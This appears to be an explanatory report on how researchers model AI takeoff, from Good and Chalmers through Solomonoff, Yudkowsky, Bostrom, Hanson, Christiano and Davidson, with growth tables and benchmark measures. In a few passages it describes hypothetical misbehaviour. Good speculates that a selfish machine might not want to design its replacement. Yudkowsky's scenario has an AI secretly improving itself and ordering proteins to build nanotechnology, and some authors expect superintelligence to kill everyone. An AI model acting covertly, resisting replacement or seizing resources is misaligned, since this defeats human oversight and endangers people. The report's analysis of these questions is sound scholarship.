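# After human-level AI: how researchers model takeoff and what they expect from superintelligence

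## What takeoff means and how it is measured

Takeoff is the transition from machines that roughly match people at intellectual work to machines that far exceed them. Researchers have argued about it since 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo people at everything intellectual would also outdo them at designing machines. They disagree about whether progress will continue as before, speed up, or keep accelerating once AI can do the work of the people who build it. This question was speculative for decades but has become practical. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

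### The basic terms

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that does about as well as a skilled person at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define it less strictly, as AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of these tasks, since current models already are.

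Superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far outperforms the best people, or large organisations of people, at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that beats every human at Go does not qualify, because its strength lies in one domain. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the standard by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole specialised research field, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

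Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make more capable AI, which then helps even more, might carry AI from one level to the other. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term whether humans still do almost all of the work or none of it, and he includes loops whose gains quickly fade. Favaro and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, criticise this inconsistency and ask instead whether AI capabilities would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. Ord's broad definition is more convenient because it leaves open how strong the loop is.

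Researchers use "intelligence explosion" in two senses, and confusing them can make researchers seem to disagree when they don't. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. A tenfold speed-up that lasted two years and then levelled off would be an explosion under Chan's definition but not Cunningham's. From here on, this report uses Chan's definition, and uses Ord's term "singular growth" for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects singular growth; the infinity shows that the model must fail before that date. A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of chips stays fixed.

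### When, how long, how smoothly and how far

Debates about takeoff often conflate four questions: when it starts, how long it lasts, whether progress is continuous or jumps, and how far it goes. Answering one does little to settle the others. For instance, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) separates a fast takeoff, in which capability rises very rapidly, from a discontinuous one, in which it rises much faster than past trends would have predicted. If the trend is steep enough, capability can rise enormously in a year without departing from it. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

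The length of a takeoff depends on the starting point used to measure it. Astral Codex Ten discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Under this forecast, takeoff lasts three to four years if measured from the 20% threshold, but at most a year if measured from human-level AI.

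Researchers also use "slow" and "fast" in different ways. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead defined speed by world output. He called a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, therefore calls Christiano's slow takeoff extremely rapid by historical standards. Bostrom and Christiano also measure different things. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*,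 insists that takeoff speed refers to how quickly the intelligence of AI systems changes, not how quickly the world around them visibly does.

A takeoff would eventually level off, as growth in any finite system does. Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could stall well before the limits of intelligence, at the best that silicon chips or neural networks allow. Work on when a takeoff would start mostly belongs to a separate literature on AI "timelines", but takeoff research covers it where one model predicts both the start date and the takeoff.

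### Computing power and effective compute

Most models of takeoff treat computing power, or "compute", as a main input. AI companies use training compute to make models, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including those that do research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the three because a shortage of any one could hold back progress even if the others were plentiful. An input or task that limits the whole result in this way is called a bottleneck.

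AI also progresses through gains in algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching a given level of capability with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had made it possible to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 with 1/700 of the compute, an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

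A better algorithm thus has the same effect as a delivery of extra chips, and this allows researchers to fold everything into one quantity, effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

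They round this down to tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

The hardware and spending factors multiply to 3.75, which agrees well with the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. The factor for algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. According to Genewein and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it nearer sixfold a year, which would double the product of all three factors to 22.5. Another decade of 2.5-fold yearly growth in spending would multiply it by about 9,500, far more than the present world economy could pay for. If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms would still give 4.5-fold growth a year.

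Effective compute is also an input, and nobody knows exactly how much capability it produces. If each further step in capability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute yields one step a year. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think the true relationship could be either of these or anything in between.

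### The shapes of growth

Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency and d*A*/d*t* for the speed at which research improves it. If a 1% rise in *A* raises d*A*/d*t* by exactly 1%, *A* grows by the same percentage every year and doubles at regular intervals. If it raises d*A*/d*t* by more than 1%, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if by less than 1%, each takes longer. Cunningham and colleagues use this 1% threshold as their test for self-sustaining acceleration, with all outside inputs held fixed. The table shows how much the difference matters when the first doubling takes a year in every case.

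| Doubling time | Five successive doublings, in months | Shape of growth | Time to grow 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthens | 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | Slower than exponential | 80 months |
| Stays constant | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential | 60 months |
| Shrinks | 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 | Superexponential | 40 months |

"Carrying on as before" therefore means a constant doubling time, which for effective compute is already tenfold growth a year. Much of the takeoff debate is about whether doubling times would shrink once AI did all the research on AI. The usual measure is the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. On a fixed stock of chips, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so doubling times shrink if *r* is above 1 and lengthen if it is below 1. Ord shows that whether shrinking doubling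 times lead to singular growth depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor.

### Three yardsticks

Using such a table requires a quantity whose doublings can be counted. Capability has no natural unit, so researchers mostly rely on the three measures below.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, merges 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, into a single score. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

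score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped (logistic) curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, one that is one unit more capable scores 73%, and one that is two units more capable scores 88%. Fitting all the values at once, across many models and benchmarks, lets researchers compare models that were never run on the same benchmark.

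The ECI's weakness is that its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of IQ. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that GPT-5 scored 2.7 before Epoch AI changed the convention. A model that scores 165 is therefore not 10% better than GPT-5. Even treating every ten-point step as equally large depends on the choice of the logistic curve. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own an abstract number, and publishes a chart that converts it into expected benchmark scores.

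The time horizon uses a more tangible unit, the time a skilled person takes to do a task. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To measure it, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI on the same tasks, fits a curve to the AI's success rate against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The time horizon reflects how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier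 AI Models*.

The benchmark's tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, but most jobs are messier. METR (2026) gives time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on vision. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal data from OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research work are also much shorter than the benchmark suggests. According to Ord, the measure is also limited in principle, because an AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at tasks of the kind in the test but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

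The ECI has risen roughly linearly over time, while the time horizon has grown exponentially. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different vertical scales. Ord notes that the Elo ratings of chess programs have also improved roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the programs' odds against a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and a statement that AI is "improving exponentially" or "levelling off" means little unless one knows the scale. Lewis calculates that if capability rose in proportion to the time horizon in hours, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all previous progress in AI. Modellers often avoid this problem by tracking algorithmic efficiency, which has a real zero and a real unit. In Ord's view, this means they model an explosion of AI labour but leave out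 any growth in intelligence itself.

World output, the third measure, is measured in dollars and covers everything people pay for. Economists often call its growth explosive when it reaches 30% a year or more. But world output may not show AI's effects until very late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* works through a case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that doubling begins, AI output is one eighty-first of human output, and tripling it adds only about 2.4% to world output, less than an ordinary year's growth. World output falls just short of doubling over those four years, so a perfectly steady trend in AI narrowly fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

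### Five positions

Researchers who accept that the feedback loop exists still disagree about what would slow it down. Those who follow Good and expect a sudden intelligence explosion think very little would, so AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or months, perhaps before the wider world had changed much. Christiano and others who expect fast but continuous change think weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time human-level AI arrives. Davidson, Daniel Eth and others make a narrower argument about the mechanism. They argue that automated research could set off an explosion through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Such an explosion could be quite continuous.

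Another group of economists and forecasters doubts that software alone can drive the acceleration. They expect the feedback loop to need more chips, energy, data and physical experiments, which only a growing economy can supply, so any acceleration would have to involve the whole economy. Finally, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues describe this as the possibility that AGI has profound effects, but none larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and at a pace societies can adapt to. Defenders of this view expect the changes to take decades, because people and institutions need that long to put a new technology to use.

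## The case for a sudden intelligence explosion

### Good's argument and its missing premise

People who expect a sudden intelligence explosion usually start from I. J. Good. As early as 1959 Good, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

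1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called the last step unquestionable, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

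The first three steps are hard to fault. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), closes a small gap between designing a machine better than any people can design and designing one better than itself. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then anything better than people at design can improve on it, including the machine itself.

The fourth step is weaker, because even an endless series of improvements is not an explosion if the gains shrink. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and a 2.5% gain in the one after. Intelligence would keep rising but never get more than about 21% above its starting point. Good's argument therefore depends on an unstated premise that each improvement makes the next at least as easy.

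A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences applied Good's argument to teaching. Suppose a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity may limit how far teaching can go. AI design may well differ from teaching in both respects, but whether it does is an empirical question that Good's logic cannot settle.

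### Chalmers's three levels

Chalmers restated the argument as three premises, so that a sceptic would have to say which one fails. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ if it is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ if it is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

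He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could eventually emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The step to AI+ depends on how people make AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, such as machine learning, more intelligent systems should follow. Emulating a human brain would not be enough, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

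In Chalmers's argument, the explosion happens in the step from AI+ to AI++. He considers a sequence of systems, each of which exceeds its maker in intelligence by at least a fixed amount, δ, so that enough steps lead to AI++. To guarantee each next step, he relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis is a more exact version of the premise missing from Good's argument.

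The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition of the sequence excludes shrinking increases, which is true but does not show that real systems will satisfy the definition. He accepts that the thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems are not much better designers. The scale also matters, as it does with benchmark scores, because a sequence that explodes on one measure may not explode on a logarithmic one. Chalmers concluded that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on this thesis, and regretted that none of the 26 published responses had focused on it.

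Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists active prevention, a lack of motivation, and disasters such as nuclear war. He does not count everything that might block superintelligence as a defeater, since that would make the conclusion trivially true.

Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, although he considers years a reasonable guess for the last step. So even if every premise is true, his argument supports superintelligence more than it supports a sudden jump. He supports the jump with a separate assumption that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain.

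### How faster machines could shorten each step

The simplest model of this speed-up assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once AI does the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast and finish the next two years of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

By the end of year four, there have been infinitely many doublings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, described the idea this way in a 1996 essay he has since marked obsolete. The idea goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, whose model is more detailed.

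Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only human computer scientists work on it. Adding an equal number of artificial scientists would cut this to two years. Let *c* be the size of the combined research community, with the human community as 1, *x* the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Then:

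d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The constant *A* is (ln 2)/4, which gives the four-year halving time when *c* is 1. Spending enlarges the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper, so each dollar buys more artificial scientists. For any positive *R*, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy as many artificial scientists as there are human ones, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth a little over twenty-one. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because this feedback drives most of the growth.

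Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, but predicted that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in about eleven years. He expected the process to become affordable around 2025, based on hardware costs alone.

In both models, each doubling takes the same amount of research. The table shows how changing this assumption affects the simple version, where each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of research.

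| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Successive doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite by year 4 |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Infinite by year 8 |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | Ever slower growth |

Computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and Solomonoff admitted that he could only have faith that technologies nobody had yet discovered would continue the trend. But he also thought he might have underestimated large machines. Human scientists share ideas mostly in words, while the parts of one machine could share everything, so a machine *n* times as large might do far more than *n* times as much science.

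Ord recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed-up does not have to be exponential for infinitely many generations of machines to fit into a finite time. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast. The total time is then 2 × (1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the total is 2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), which grows without limit, so no finite time is enough.

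*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) did most to spread the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, compared the coming change with the rise of humans, who can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can in the world. He argued that machines would speed this up again and create still more intelligent successors on a shorter time scale. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he thought it might also come from computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology. The change might surprise even the researchers who triggered it, because they would think they were just adjusting some parameters.

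Vinge also noted that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach a human insight, so a speed-up only matters much if the quality of thought also improves or is already high. If the runaway failed to happen, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Computing power per dollar has instead continued to grow. The runaway remains possible, but steady growth in hardware is not evidence that it has begun.

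### What human evolution suggests about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that better thinking matters more than faster thinking. He asks how much further improvement an AI would get by reinvesting its improvements in itself, and compares this to a nuclear reactor, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces through fission. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

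The comparison separates the size of the returns, *k*, from the time it takes to reinvest them. If *k* is below 1, AI self-improvement fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, AI grows along with the world economy, which is roughly the view of the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in a long debate. A sudden explosion requires a *k* well above 1 and quick reinvestment, through better code or rented computers rather than new chip factories. Speed matters because gains compound. A gain of 0.1% every hour grows to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than a single investment that returns 100-fold over the same period.

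Yudkowsky bases his belief in high returns mainly on human evolution. In his example, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. He finds no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the last. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so better thinking did not require exponentially larger brains. And brains grew even though they use about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing returns, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work with less energy.

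He then argues that an AI that redesigned itself should make similar gains faster and faster, because each improvement would increase the skill it applied to the next. Natural selection, by contrast, improved brains from outside, with a method that stayed essentially the same. He expects a self-improving system either to get stuck without outside help or to improve explosively, with few outcomes in between.

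One objection is that selection for intelligence probably intensified as our ancestors came to compete more by intelligence, which could hide a rise in the difficulty of improving it. Yudkowsky answers with population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. For a 3% advantage among half a million individuals, that means a 6% chance and 875 generations. Mutations with a much smaller advantage would rarely have spread, so the benefit of each one cannot have fallen very far. But this argument limits the fall in reproductive benefit, not directly the fall in intelligence gained. Yudkowsky acknowledges that mutations adding little intelligence could still have spread if people strongly preferred mates who were even slightly cleverer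 than others.

Perhaps humans outdo chimpanzees mainly because language lets knowledge accumulate, a gain that a species can make only once. Yudkowsky doubts that humans, as such a young species, have already made most of that gain, since AIs might copy complete skills from one another. He concedes that growth records alone can hardly settle the question.

The fossil record is decent evidence against the claim that further gains in intelligence always require exponentially more effort. It can't be used to estimate *k*, because nobody can measure how much intelligence increased between two fossils. The record also ends at the human level, though Yudkowsky sees no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply there. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are scientifically implausible.

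An ability that Yudkowsky placed late in an intelligence explosion has arrived before one. In his scenario, an AI first uses up the quick gains from software and extra computers. By then it can predict the structure of proteins, and it orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build molecular nanotechnology. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without improving itself. This does not refute his view of returns.

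### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom gave the question of returns its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows with the system's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, *I* grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to *I*, then *I* grows at a rate proportional to *I*² and would reach infinity in a finite time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, then *I* grows linearly.

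Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, around the human level. A system might be missing a single insight that, once found, would greatly improve it at once. A system that had just learned to read well could absorb the world's libraries. If the software came last, plenty of computers would already exist to run it. He also thought people exaggerate the distance between a dull person and a genius, which is small on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, so AI might cross it quickly.

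The equation can't predict anything until someone measures recalcitrance independently, because any history of growth will fit some value of it. The argument therefore depends on Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, and recent AI development has weakened two of them. Developers already train models on much of the public internet and run them on the largest computers they can afford, so a newly human-level system would have less unread text and fewer idle machines to use than Bostrom assumed. A missing insight remains possible, but its likelihood is hard to estimate because nobody has discovered it yet.

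### Do trained models fit the picture?

The idea of letting a machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger, also comes from Good (1962), who remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. Later writers often pictured a program that rewrites its own code and immediately runs the better version.

Large language models don't fit this picture well. Their abilities lie in billions of numerical weights that are set by training, not written by programmers. An AI might devise a better training method in an afternoon, but developers would still need a long, expensive training run to produce a better large model with it.

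*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts self-improving systems by whether they change the prompt, stored memories and skills, the weights, or the surrounding code that organises the model's work. Most of these systems soon stop improving. In Self-Refine, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own surrounding code, relies on external benchmarks to tell whether a change has helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that lasting self-improvement may require a system to have a sufficiently complete description of itself, which current models appear to lack.

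This evidence counts mainly against a model that relies only on its own judgement. AI researchers get outside feedback from experiments, and AI systems that do research can too. A model could therefore help build a better successor without understanding its own weights, much as people build AI without understanding their own brains. Good's argument covers this route, since he wrote about machines that design better machines. The wait for each training run is a bigger problem for a *sudden* explosion. In Yudkowsky's comparison, this delay makes the process more like Fermi's reactor, which depended on delayed neutrons, than like a bomb.

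Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that modern AI is "grown, not crafted", meaning that engineers run the training process but do not design or understand what comes out. They still think AI could speed up its own development, and they stress that machines have advantages over brains, since transistors switch far faster than neurons fire and developers can copy a finished system at will. But they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone whether takeoff was sudden or slow, and that this outcome is easier to predict than how or when it will come about. In 2013, Yudkowsky had already allowed for anything from seconds to years between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence.

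## The case for fast but continuous change

### The 2008 debate

Robin Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that intelligent machines would speed up growth enormously, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together. The two debated this on their shared blog in late 2008 and later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden rise in one AI's abilities. Yudkowsky predicted that a single AI, perhaps built by a small team, would begin to improve itself and within weeks or hours become far more capable than anything else in the world. He said a foom lasting two years would lead to the same conclusions. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project might stay secret that long.

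Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can undercut most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's work. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help their makers build better ones, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

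Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop left out the human brain, since better software did not redesign the people who used it. An AI, he argued, could rewrite the process that does the improving. All of human history had depended on brains of a fixed design, so he considered past growth a poor guide to what would follow.

They also disagreed about how easily rivals could copy a leader. Hanson argued that leaked information, shared standards and reliance on suppliers narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he counts only three events in the last few million years that suddenly and lastingly raised growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains spread more equally each time, and he thinks all three came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. He accepts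 that AIs able to redesign themselves would be new, but says that dozens of other new factors have appeared without such an effect.

Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because anyone can choose the historical comparison that suits them. Three events are a small sample, and Hanson describes them as weak evidence. But Yudkowsky's case for high returns relies heavily on only one of them, the evolution of human intelligence.

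### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had already estimated how much each of these events sped up growth. He modelled two million years of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth, or "modes". For early periods he used population estimates, since population tracks output well when most people live near subsistence. He added the growth of animal brains for comparison.

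| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140-fold |

World output actually doubles about every 15 years. The 6.3 years is the pace that the model approaches once the slow transition from farming to industry is complete. Hanson combined the output *x* of an old mode with the output *y* of a new one by the formula

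output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger *a* makes the switch more abrupt, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit for farming was 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour. For industry it was only 0.094, perhaps because industry and farming helped each other.

To estimate how fast the next mode would grow, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble one of the previous three. Dividing 6.3 years by each of those speed-ups gives a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), also by Hanson, gives a wider range, with a 60- to 250-fold speed-up leading to doublings every week to every month. That range also fits the 6.3-year figure. Dividing the actual 15-year doubling time by the same speed-ups gives about three weeks to three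 months.

These numbers are all less precise than they look. Hanson's alternative model, with four modes instead of three, fitted the data almost as well but implied a next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. His growth rate for the foraging era depends on only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. One growth modeller, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, thinks the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than informal debate.

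Hanson argues that cheap machine workers could cause such a change. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so these machines would affect nearly everything, while even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut manufacturing costs. The machines would only have to do most mental work as well as people do, so Hanson's forecast doesn't require superintelligence or AI that rewrites itself.

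### Christiano's argument from slightly worse systems

According to *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a project that maps the disagreements, Paul Christiano expects an intelligence explosion but no sudden jump in ability around human level. Hanson expects neither, and Yudkowsky expects both.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) introduced a test under which a takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. He expects this to happen, and also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If the four years could overlap with the one-year doubling, every takeoff would count as slow, since output at least doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling.

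Christiano argues that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. If an AI could make the economy grow by 100% a year, a somewhat weaker one that could make it grow by 50% should come earlier, probably by years. Likewise, before any AI is excellent at improving AI, there will be AIs that are mediocre at it, and developers will already be using them to make the easier improvements.

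Christiano also uses this reasoning to answer the argument from human evolution, which is that a small change in design might bring a huge gain, since humans are much better than chimpanzees at technology despite having similar brains. He replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability. AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so they are less likely to leave such a large gain unused until late in development.

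The argument is weaker if useful AI depends on one missing part. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of emulating a human brain on a computer, where 99% of the work might produce far less than 99% of the ability. A slightly worse version would still exist, but it would be nearly useless.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the economy would give much warning. He and Christiano debated this in September 2021, in an exchange published as *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*. In Christiano's story, output grows very fast for several years before human-level AI arrives. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. Growth could stay that low even if AI abilities rose smoothly, as long as companies were slow to use them.

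### How often technology jumps

Researchers can roughly check Christiano's argument against the history of technology. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts looked for cases where a technology suddenly jumped ahead of its past trend. It collected many candidates by asking people for examples, and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. It found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less clear.

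Large jumps do happen, but the study doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers went looking for them. Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the measure used. The first nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive energy per kilogram, but not clearly per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time to send a message across the ocean from days to minutes or hours, although telegraphs had been spreading on land for years. A steadily improving technology can therefore have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold.

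### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) estimates how long takeoff would last, which Christiano's argument leaves open. Davidson credits many of the core ideas to Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 debate. Researchers at Epoch AI turned Davidson's model into a program.

Davidson first estimates how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can automate all tasks than to train AI that can automate 20% of them. His median estimate is about 3.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 3,000-fold. He then estimates how quickly developers will cross this gap by spending more, buying better chips and finding better algorithms.

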